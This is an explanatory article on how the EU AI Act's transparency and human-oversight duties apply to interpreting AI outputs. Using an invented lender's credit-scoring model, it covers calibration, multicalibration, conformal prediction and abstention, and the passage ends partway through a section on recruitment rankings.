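# Technical measures for interpreting AI outputs, and the transparency duties they serve

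## Outputs, explanations and the people who rely on them

Organisations use AI systems to score and rank people and to advise on decisions about them, such as who gets a loan or which job applicants a recruiter calls. The staff who use these systems need to know what the results mean, how far to trust them and when to set them aside. Interpretation measures are technical features that help staff work this out. Some are simple, such as a well-tested probability, while others compute the factors behind a single result. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires systems in sensitive fields to be designed so that the organisations using them can interpret the results.

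A loan officer opens an application and sees "40% risk of default" on the screen. She can refuse, approve, ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. To choose well, she also needs to know what counts as a default and over what period, how often applicants with this score actually default, and which facts about this applicant produced the score.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender's model bases its predictions only on whether an applicant has high debt and whether they have missed a payment. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 25% or more.

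| High debt | Missed payment | Predicted risk of default | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | Approve |
| Yes | No | 10% | Approve |
| No | Yes | 15% | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | Refuse |

The officer's applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and so is in the last row. High debt alone adds 5 points to the lowest risk and a missed payment alone adds 10, but together they add 35. It is not obvious which of the two the extra 20 points should be attributed to.

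A model this small hardly needs explaining. It might not count as an AI system in law, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. Real scoring models use far more facts and combine them in ways that nobody can read off a table. With only four rows, though, a reader can check any explanation against them.

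### From a score to a decision

An output is whatever an AI system returns for a case. The European Commission sorts outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A prediction, such as the 40%, estimates an unknown value from known ones. Content is new material, such as a refusal letter that a language model drafts. The word "refuse", if the screen also showed it for the officer to consider, would be a recommendation. A decision is a choice that takes effect without a person intervening.

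The line between a recommendation and a decision depends on how the organisation works. In the Commission's reading, recommendations become decisions once they are set to apply automatically. If the lender starts sending out refusals without anyone opening the file, its software's output changes from a recommendation to a decision, even though the code is the same. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every file without reading it is formally still receiving recommendations, so the label on an output does not show how much human judgment went into the result.

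A threshold, the value of the score at which the decision changes, turns 40% into a refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out the steps in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, using loans as their running example. The bank can't observe in advance whether a person will repay, so it estimates the probability of repayment as p̂(x̃), where x̃ is the data it has on file and p̂ is its trained model. Both the data and the model can be wrong. The bank approves the loan if p̂(x̃) is greater than a threshold τ. The invented lender refuses loans with a default risk of 25% or more, so it approves only those with a repayment probability above 75%, which makes τ 0.75.

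The threshold τ depends on how much worse it is to lend to someone who defaults than to turn away someone who would have paid, so data about borrowers cannot determine it. If a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a risk of exactly 25% (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). If the two amounts were equal, the break-even point would be 50%, and the same applicant would get the loan with the same 40% score. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting the threshold an ethical decision for the decision maker. Even a good explanation of the model accounts only for the 40% score, not for the 25% threshold.

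### Provider, deployer and affected person

Article 3 of the AI Act defines two of the parties. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells the scoring system to the lender, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds a system for its own use is both. The loan officer works for the deployer and is neither party herself.

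The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI output. The Act gives affected persons rights but does not define the term. Of the 68 definitions in Article 3, only the one for AI literacy mentions "affected persons". The article does not define "output", "transparency", "interpretability" or "explanation" either.

The software firm, the lender and the applicant each know different things. The firm knows its model but nothing about this applicant. The lender has the applicant's file but may have little idea how the model works, and the applicant knows whether the file is accurate.

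### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, justification

Writers on AI often merge these four notions, which causes a good deal of confusion about what a technical measure can achieve.

Transparency concerns what information about a system and its outputs is disclosed, and to whom. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines it in roughly this way and adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding either. Even if the software firm handed over its code and every parameter of the model, the officer would be no closer to knowing what to do with the 40% figure. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) makes a similar point about borrowers, some of whom learn only that a "black box" was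 involved, while others receive formulas and weights with nothing to connect them to their own situation. Recital 27 of the Act describes transparency more broadly, including traceability and explainability as well as informing deployers of a system's limits and affected persons of their rights.

The phrase "transparency obligations for deployers" can refer to three different sets of duties. The first are duties that providers owe to deployers. Article 13 requires a high-risk system (one in a category subject to the Act's strictest product requirements, such as credit scoring) to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The system must also come with instructions for use, which set out its purpose, performance and limits. The second are duties that deployers owe to other people. Article 26 obliges deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions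 about them, and Article 86 gives some affected persons a right to an explanation. The third are in the chapter of the Act where the phrase itself appears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain that deployers' duties in that chapter concern deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published text.

Interpretability concerns whether a person can understand a model or its output, and a person can understand one without the other. Górski calls a model interpretable if someone sufficiently versed in machine learning can in principle understand it, and gives logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, as an example. The lender's four rows easily meet that definition. Yet the officer could know all four by heart without knowing whether "default" means one late instalment or a loan the lender has written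 off. She could also understand precisely what the 40% means, and how often such predictions come true, without knowing how the model produces it.

Interpretability also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system and separates three cases. In "shallow" opacity, a loan applicant does not know the reasons for a decision, but the lender could find them out. In the standard black-box case, the analysts do not know them either. In "deep" opacity, no analyst could ever find them out. Disclosure by the lender can remove only shallow opacity.

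In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) define an explanation as an answer to somebody's question. They chose this definition from at least five in the literature because it comes closest to how lawyers understand the word. On this view, an explanation has to carry enough information for its intended audience, but it can address an average customer rather than each individual. It also follows that the 40% has no single explanation. "Why 40 and not 15?" is a question about one case, while "How does a missed payment usually affect the model's output?" is about all cases, and a correct answer to the second may not help with the first.

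An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, even if the model is flawed. Sovrano and colleagues point out that if a model discriminates against a group, an explanation that correctly shows the discrimination is still faithful.

Justification is about whether the decision was right, and for what reasons. In Müller's view, someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants reasons that would support the decision as well as its causes. Górski makes the same point by borrowing an old distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how a system reached a result, and the context of justification, which covers whether legal and social norms support that result.

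An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is wrong. Suppose the lender's applicant never missed a payment, but a clerk recorded another customer's late instalment in the applicant's file. "High debt and a missed payment, hence 40%, hence refused" is then a faithful explanation. The refusal is still wrong by the lender's own standard, because the applicant belongs in the 10% row and the lender approves at 10%.

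Correct data would not remove every difficulty. If the 40% is accurate, six in ten of the applicants in that row would have repaid, but nobody can tell which six on the day of the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between whether a decision is right on the evidence, given the lender's chosen threshold, and whether it is right about the person. A refusal can meet the first standard and fail the second. Sometimes the explanation is also evidence against the decision. In one of Górski's examples, an explanation shows that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, which the applicant could take to court as a sign of age discrimination.

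Scholars disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which gives the main factors behind a decision and then the reasons it is right and just. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports Henin and Le Métayer's view that the two differ in kind. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves "justification" for whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for everyone it might be used to assess. That question is worth asking separately because, even if the lender's model served its customers well as a group, the refusal based on another person's late instalment would still be wrong.

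### Why the same words mean different things

Few of these definitions are standard. NIST uses explainability for "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper that draws on work with Canadian companies, does the reverse, using interpretability for how the model functions and explainability for why it made a particular decision. Specialists also confuse the terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), a chapter on schools, attributed to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton a scheme with explainability as the overarching term. A footnote added later says that Lipton's overarching term is interpretability and that the mistake was an oversight. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate the two words and others use them interchangeably, often because of habits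 in their discipline rather than any shared theory.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably and that this ambiguity creates a liability risk. The missing definitions are a real gap, but the criticism seems too strong for Article 13, which requires transparency so that deployers can interpret the output. The practical risk is greater in contracts and sales material. A lender that buys an "explainable" system might get either an account of how the model works or reasons for individual results, depending on how the term is used.

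### What the officer, the auditor and the applicant need to know

The officer has one file in front of her and has to decide whether to go along with the score. She needs:

- the meaning of the 40%: what event, over what period, among which borrowers;
- how reliable such scores have been, and whether this applicant resembles the people on whom the provider tested the system;
- the facts the model used, so that she can compare them with the file;
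- where the threshold lies, and whether she has the authority to depart from it.

She also needs to know roughly what the model leaves out. For example, she can consider whether the applicant will start a much better-paid job next month, which the two-fact model cannot take into account. Recital 72 of the Act covers much of this in its general statement that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate its functionality and comprehend its strengths and limitations.

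An auditor from the lender or a supervisory authority examines the refusals as a group. The auditor checks whether about 40% of the borrowers with that score defaulted, and whether the figure holds for women as well as men. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can stand in for race or gender, which no single file would reveal. The auditor also asks who chose 25% and why, and whether the explanations that officers and customers receive match the model. Freiesleben and colleagues note that several models with equal support can give conflicting predictions for the same person. If an equally good model put this applicant at 20%, the refusal would depend on little more than which model the lender happened to adopt. All these checks require records because, as *Record Sufficiency* argues, people cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody wrote down.

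The applicant needs to know what part the system played, which facts counted against them and whom to approach. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* suggests giving the main factors in a decision, or explaining why a similar-looking case had a different outcome.

Which of these helps depends on what the applicant wants to do next. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between recourse and contestation. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct and asks what they would have to change to get the loan, while someone contesting it believes the lender has made a mistake and needs evidence that would oblige the lender to reverse it. The applicant with the other customer's late instalment on file is contesting the refusal. Following advice to pay down their debt would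 move them to the 15% row and get them the loan, but it would leave the false entry on file.

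## Why EU law requires outputs that deployers can interpret

The software firm has much of the information the loan officer needs to understand the 40% figure. It decided what would count as a default, which past borrowers the model would learn from, and what would appear on the officer's screen. Under the AI Act, the firm must build and document a system whose outputs the lender can interpret, and the lender must assign capable people to oversee it.

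### Who owes what to whom

| Who owes the duty | What it involves | To whom | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the software firm) | A design that lets deployers interpret outputs, with instructions for use | Deployer | 13 |
| Provider | A system that overseers can understand, override and stop | Deployer's staff | 14 |
| Provider | Technical documentation that shows compliance | Authorities and notified bodies | 11, Annex IV |
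| Deployer (the lender) | Use according to the instructions, capable overseers, monitoring | No named recipient; authorities enforce it | 26(1), (2), (5) |
| Deployer | Reports of risks and serious incidents | Provider and authorities | 26(5) |
| Deployer | Notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Affected person | 26(11) |

Article 13(1) requires a design that lets deployers both interpret an output and use it "appropriately" (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). How much transparency is enough depends on the two companies' obligations under the Act. The lender, for instance, has to monitor the system, so it must be able to recognise when the scores no longer match what borrowers do. If nobody at the lender could check that, the design would seem to fall short, however much code the firm disclosed.

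The instructions for use must be complete and correct, and also concise and comprehensible to deployers. Much of their required content concerns performance: the accuracy the system reached in testing, the circumstances that could lower it and, when appropriate, the results for particular groups of people. Three other items bear directly on interpretation:

- Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's own capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, "where applicable". If the scoring software can list the facts that pushed a score up, the instructions must describe that function.
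- Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, again where applicable. A definition of "default" belongs here, such as three missed instalments within two years.
- Article 13(3)(d) covers the measures for human oversight, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. An on-screen warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the test data would be one. This item has no "where applicable".

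Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system while it runs. The provider must supply the system so that these people can interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, override an output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software firm might program the warning about unusual applicants itself and specify that the lender should have a second officer review those files.

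Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) explains that the documentation lets national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess whether products conform to EU rules) check compliance, while the instructions give deployers a selection from it. This selection keeps the instructions readable and can protect the provider's trade secrets. Annex IV also requires the provider to assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs, so an authority can ask to see that assessment even though the lender may never read it.

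Article 26 requires the lender to follow the instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who understands the 40% but is not allowed to depart from it lacks the necessary authority, and the lender, not the software firm, is responsible for that failure. The lender must also keep the system's logs and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority. The Act treats banks as meeting the general monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

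### Penalties, dates and the separate rules on labelling

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that Article 13 binds providers through Article 16(a), which obliges them to make their systems comply with the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements also include Articles 11 and 14. Article 99 caps fines for breaching Article 16 or 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%. Member States write the detailed rules on penalties, which under Article 99(1) may include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

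For a software firm with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts instead, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. A 2026 amendment extended this treatment to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

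No company can yet incur a fine for breaching Article 13. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, as Article 113 provides, but most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start a year later, and the EU postponed them just before they did. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two new dates:

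- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields that Annex III lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The amending regulation delayed the duties because the technical standards that providers were supposed to rely on were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment (Recital 2). The Commission had proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament and Council rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. The general scheme no longer covers machinery, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation.

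Even after December 2027, some deployers will be using systems that were not designed to meet Article 13. If at least one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that design without additional obligations until it changes the design significantly. A lender that buys an established scoring product in 2028 should therefore ask when the provider first sold that version and what has changed since.

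The postponement did not change most of Article 50. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, warns companies not to treat the new dates as a general pause. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had duties on deepfakes and emotion recognition, and providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers must also mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect, and the grace period for generators already on sale ended on 2 December 2026.

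None of these rules concerns what an output means. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that collects applicants' details and passes them to the scoring model. Article 50 requires the chatbot to identify itself as AI, but that disclosure doesn't help the applicant or the officer understand the 40%. Under Article 50(6), the disclosure rules don't affect the duties for high-risk systems, so a system that both chats with applicants and scores them would have to meet both sets of requirements.

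### The case for the duty, and objections to it

Recital 72 justifies the transparency rules by the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. That alone does not explain why deployers in particular must be able to interpret outputs. Read together with Article 14, it supports an argument with four premises:

1. Outputs will sometimes be wrong.
2. A person is supposed to catch the errors.
3. That person cannot catch them without understanding the output.
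4. Only the provider can build in the means of understanding it.

AI outputs are sometimes wrong, and Schnurr gives several reasons to expect this. Most outputs are probabilistic, the training data may cover only some of the cases a system will handle, and those cases change over time. Some goals, such as fairness, may also be too abstract for developers to encode fully in the system.

In some of the uses the Act regulates, "wrong" has no settled meaning. Schnurr's example is recruitment, where it is unclear by what standard, and from whose point of view, a candidate is the right choice. This is a serious problem for measuring accuracy, but a recruiter can still recognize some errors without a general definition. If a system ranks a candidate low because it misread the dates on her CV, the ranking rests on a mistake whatever one thinks a good hire is. And where nobody can count a system's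 failures, its grounds for a particular output are among the few things left to check.

A harder objection to relying on a person to catch errors is that the person may be less reliable than the system. Schnurr himself proposes that high-risk systems should normally be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task. If an average officer replaces such a system's scores with her own judgment, she generally won't improve the results and may well make them worse. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and she reverses half of those. If she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, she removes 50 errors and adds 45, leaving five fewer than before. If she reverses 6%, she adds 54, and the lender ends up with four more errors than the system would have made alone.

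However, the officer does not have to be more accurate than the model overall, because she can use information it lacks, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant paid on time. The Act also treats oversight as a backstop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements, which include accuracy, data governance and risk management. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Still, the arithmetic shows that oversight helps only if the overseer can tell which outputs to doubt, and whether real overseers can do so is an empirical question.

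In one sense, the officer clearly doesn't need to understand the output to do that, because she could find the misfiled late instalment by checking every applicant's payment records, without knowing anything about the model. Schnurr suggests that stating how uncertain the system is about a given output may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than explaining the output. Explanations can also do harm. He cites research in which people more readily followed explanations that confirmed their existing beliefs, and let the explanation of one case influence their decisions on later ones.

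Günther and colleagues show how easily a professional could misread a technically correct explanation. In their example, a doctor's software gives a number for how much each fact about a patient contributes to the predicted risk of heart disease. The number for age is negative for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may well conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. In some models the risk would be lower, because a change in age also changes the numbers for other facts.

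These objections count against one kind of understanding, knowledge of how the model arrived at its result, but not against a more basic kind. An officer who does not know what event the 40% refers to, or which records it draws on, cannot compare it with the file, and she also has to interpret any statement of uncertainty. If anything, the doctor's mistake strengthens the case for a duty on providers. Günther and colleagues want whoever supplies an explanation to state which conclusions it supports and which it does not, rather than expect the user to know.

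The claim that only the provider can build in the means of interpreting outputs is too strong. Some popular explanation methods work on any model from the outside, so a lender with enough access to run test cases could apply them itself or hire someone to do it. The lender also knows its staff and customers better than the provider does. And if the provider built its product on another company's general-purpose model, it may not understand the core of its own system very well.

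A weaker version of the claim is still true. Schnurr points out that some measures have to be taken during development, training or testing, when only the provider can take them. The lender cannot turn a finished black box into a simple model or work out how the system performed on test data that the lender has never seen. Article 14 is consistent with this weaker version because it lets the provider leave some measures to the deployer. When the provider uses components from other companies, Article 25(4) requires a contract that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

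### Correct use and contesting a decision

The applicant benefits only indirectly, because Article 13 entitles the lender to instructions but does not oblige anyone to show them to the applicant. Article 86 lets some affected persons obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Schnurr reads this as a right to learn what part the system played, not a right to an explanation of the output itself.

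The duty to make outputs interpretable helps the officer use the score correctly before she decides, while the duty to explain the decision helps the applicant contest it afterwards. In the case of the misfiled instalment, the officer might see "missed payment" on her screen, find nothing odd about it and refuse the loan. She would have used the system correctly. Only the applicant knows that the payment was never late, and they can object only if someone tells them that the supposed missed payment counted towards the decision.

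The provider may also discover that its scores are unreliable for self-employed people, and the lender then needs to know before it scores any more of them. Explaining individual refusals would reveal the problem slowly, because each applicant sees only their own case and most people who get a loan never ask why.

One duty can nonetheless support the other. Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could base their explanations to affected persons on material that providers supply under Article 13. A lender that cannot interpret its own system's outputs could tell an applicant little more than that the score was too high.

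### Does Article 13 require explanation algorithms?

An explanation algorithm computes an explanation for the output of a model too complex to read directly. Whether the Act requires providers to supply one is disputed, and a good deal of money depends on the answer. If documentation and training are enough, a provider can keep its existing model and improve its manual.

Panigutti and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case against a general requirement in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. According to Schnurr, they conclude that the Act does not mandate explainable AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. However, they analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, so their conclusion cannot settle how to read the text that the EU adopted in 2024.

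Schnurr takes much the same view of the final text, arguing that information about how a system works in general will usually satisfy Article 13 because it can help people infer the reasons for a particular output. Providers could supply this information by extending "model cards", which are short standardised descriptions of a model's purpose, training data and test results. Explanation algorithms or simpler models would be necessary only for specific uses with severe risks. Guidelines or standards for each field would identify these uses after weighing whether the methods work there and how much they reduce accuracy.

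The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published his paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that gave the project support or input, though they bear no responsibility for its contents. The companies have an obvious interest in a lenient reading of Article 13, but the technical half of the argument is sound. Explanation algorithms can give inaccurate or unstable results, so a law that required them everywhere would lead to some bad explanations.

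General information about a system is not always enough to explain a particular output. An officer who knows the invented lender's four-row table knows why this applicant scored 40% and what the score would have been without the missed payment. But if the lender used a model that combines several hundred facts, she could learn the whole manual and still be unable to say why one applicant scored 40% and another 15%.

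The wording of the Act offers some support for each side. Those who think documentation suffices can cite Article 13(3)(b)(iv), which covers a system's capabilities for providing explanatory information "where applicable". The natural reading is that a provider must describe such a function if the system has one. A legislature that wanted every high-risk system to have an explanation function would hardly have included that qualifier. Article 14 likewise refers to the interpretation tools "available", and only as an example.

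Article 13(1), however, governs how providers design systems. If a manual and a training course were always enough to comply, the rule would add little to the separate duties to write instructions and appoint trained overseers. Article 13(3)(d) also presupposes that the provider has put some technical measures in place to help with interpretation. Such a measure could be an explanation algorithm, but a well-tested probability, a display of the records behind a score or a warning about unusual cases would also qualify.

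More recent commentary has not settled the question. Günther and colleagues, whose examples include a doctor as the deployer of an AI system, argue only that explanations with clear statements of their limits "could help" to meet Article 13. They expect providers to rely heavily on harmonised standards, which are still being prepared.

The most defensible reading of the Act is that providers must ensure overseers can interpret the outputs they work with, but may choose how to achieve this for each system. The firm behind the four-row model could do so by printing the table and defining its terms. A firm whose model uses several hundred facts would have more to prove if its officers saw only "40%" and had a manual to consult. It could switch to a simpler model, show the officer which records the score draws on, or add an explanation algorithm and demonstrate that it works.

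## Scores and models that can be read directly

Before adding an explanation algorithm, the software firm can check that the number on the loan officer's screen matches what borrowers go on to do, and show her how uncertain it is. Both measures work with any model, even one that combines several hundred facts. Alternatively, the firm can replace its model with one she can read.

### What 40% should mean

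A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Of every 100 applicants whom the lender's model scores at 40%, about 40 should default. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) writes the condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the score and Y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. This means the average outcome among cases with the same score equals that score.

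A reliability table compares the two. Suppose the software firm tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers:

| Predicted risk | Borrowers | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 24 | 6% | 1 point |
| 10% | 300 | 27 | 9% | 1 point |
| 15% | 200 | 36 | 18% | 3 points |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of borrowers in each row. Here it is (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 0) = 1.3 percentage points. Some of that is due to chance. Even if the true risk in the third row were exactly 15%, roughly a quarter of samples of 200 borrowers would show a gap of 3 points or more.

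The lender's model produces only four different scores. Most models produce thousands, so testers sort the scores into bins, such as 0–10%, and the result depends partly on where they put the boundaries. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) avoids bins by adding up the differences between outcomes and scores, from the lowest score to the highest, and finding the range of scores over which the total error is largest.

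In practice, the bottom row is the hardest to fill. The lender refuses everyone with a score of 40%, so it never learns which of them would have repaid. The firm has to use loans made before the lender adopted the 25% threshold, use loans from a less cautious lender, or persuade this lender to approve a few such applicants as a test. The scores that lead to refusals therefore often have the least evidence behind them.

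Calibration alone is also not enough to make a score useful. In this sample, 127 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, so a model that assigned every borrower a 12.7% risk of default would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer could not use it to judge whether her applicant was more or less risky than the others.

### Right on average, wrong for a group

The 40% row is accurate overall but can still be wrong for groups within it. Suppose 20 of its 100 borrowers are self-employed and 80 are employees. If 4 of the self-employed default (20%) and 36 of the employees do (45%), the total is still 40, so the two errors cancel out and the overall check doesn't reveal them. The lender accepts a 20% risk, so the score leads it to turn away self-employed people it would want as customers. Perhaps a missed payment means less when someone's own clients pay late, but a model with only two inputs can't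 capture that difference.

Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that scores match outcomes within many groups at once. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures the error as the largest value of |E[(Y − h(X)) · c]| over all the groups, where h(X) is the score and, in the simplest case, c is 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise. For the self-employed borrowers with a 40% score, this is the group's share of all borrowers (0.02) times its calibration error (0.20), or 0.004, which looks negligible only because the group is so small. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the largest calibration error within any single group, which would be 20 points here. One of its datasets covers 30,000 credit-card customers in 15 groups, defined by characteristics such as sex, education, marital status and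 age.

*Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that these checks protect only the groups that somebody thought to include. They also need a lot of data. Even if the true risk of the 20 self-employed borrowers were 40%, four or fewer would default about 5% of the time, so an auditor should examine more cases before calling the score wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method goes back to Vovk and colleagues in 2005 and works with any model, according to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026). For the lender, it has four steps:

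1. The firm sets aside 99 past borrowers whom it did not use to train the model.
2. It gives each of them an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A borrower with a 40% risk who repaid gets 0.40, because the model gave repayment a probability of 60%. One who defaulted gets 0.60.
3. It sorts the 99 error scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
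4. For a new applicant, it works out the error score that each possible outcome would have, and keeps the outcomes at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 99 borrowers turn out like this:

| Error score | Borrowers | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Scored 5%, repaid | 37 | 37 |
| 0.10 | Scored 10%, repaid | 27 | 64 |
| 0.15 | Scored 15%, repaid | 17 | 81 |
| 0.40 | Scored 40%, repaid | 6 | 87 |
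| 0.60 | Scored 40%, defaulted | 4 | 91 |
| 0.85 | Scored 15%, defaulted | 3 | 94 |
| 0.90 | Scored 10%, defaulted | 3 | 97 |
| 0.95 | Scored 5%, defaulted | 2 | 99 |

The 90th smallest error score is 0.60. For the officer's applicant, repayment would have an error score of 0.40 and default 0.60. Neither is above 0.60, so both stay in the set. For someone with a score of 15%, default would have an error score of 0.85, so only repayment stays. The officer's screen could show "repay or default" for her applicant and "repay" for the other person.

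The firm uses the 90th lowest of the 99 earlier error scores because the new applicant's score brings the total to 100. If this applicant resembles the earlier borrowers, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise that chance.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the set-aside cases and the new one. If the firm repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh borrowers, the set would contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, but the cut-off from one particular group of 99 may give a higher or lower rate.

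Coverage can average 90% and still be very poor for the people who matter most. In the table, the sets contain the true outcome for 91 of the 99 borrowers, which is above the target, but this includes all 87 who repaid and only 4 of the 12 who defaulted. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same problem with images of skin lesions. Overall coverage was on target, but the sets included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than promised for ordinary moles. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which a 90% guarantee holds although coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, who make up 5% of the total.

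*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that extending the method's guarantee to each individual would make it trivial unless one makes further assumptions about the data. An applicant's exact combination of income, debts and history may never have occurred before, so past cases alone cannot show what happens to people exactly like them.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can guarantee coverage for each one, provided the groups are large enough. A 90% target needs at least nine set-aside cases per group, and with only nine the cut-off is the largest error. Small groups also make cut-offs erratic. In an audit of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that separate cut-offs could shrink the range for a rare group to a fifth of its width under a pooled cut-off, making it too narrow to include the patients'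 true results.

The condition that new cases resemble old ones also matters to a lender, because a recession changes who defaults. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee may not hold after such changes. The officer would still see "90%" on her screen, so someone has to keep checking that figure against recent loans.

### Abstention

A system abstains when it withholds its prediction and passes the case to a person. The lender could make its software abstain whenever the conformal set contains both outcomes, which happens for everyone with a 40% score.

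If the system always predicts the more likely outcome, it predicts repayment for all 99 borrowers and is wrong about 12 of them (12%). If it refers the ten borrowers with a 40% score instead of predicting, it makes 89 predictions and is wrong about 8 (9%). A provider should report both the share of cases referred and the error rate among the rest, because a system can reach almost any error rate by referring enough cases.

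Referring a case helps only if the officer has information that the model lacks.

Abstaining on uncertain scores does not catch unfamiliar cases. Someone who has just moved to the country may have no debts or missed payments on file because the file is empty. The lender's model gives this person a 5% risk of default, the conformal set contains only "repay", and nobody gets a warning. The provider would need a separate check on whether an applicant resembles the people in the test data.

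### Rankings with ties

Recruiters often see a ranking of candidates without probabilities. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant by textual similarity or with a language model, and ranks them for a shortlist. If the shortlist has ten places, the recruiter needs to know whether the tenth candidate is really ahead of the eleventh.

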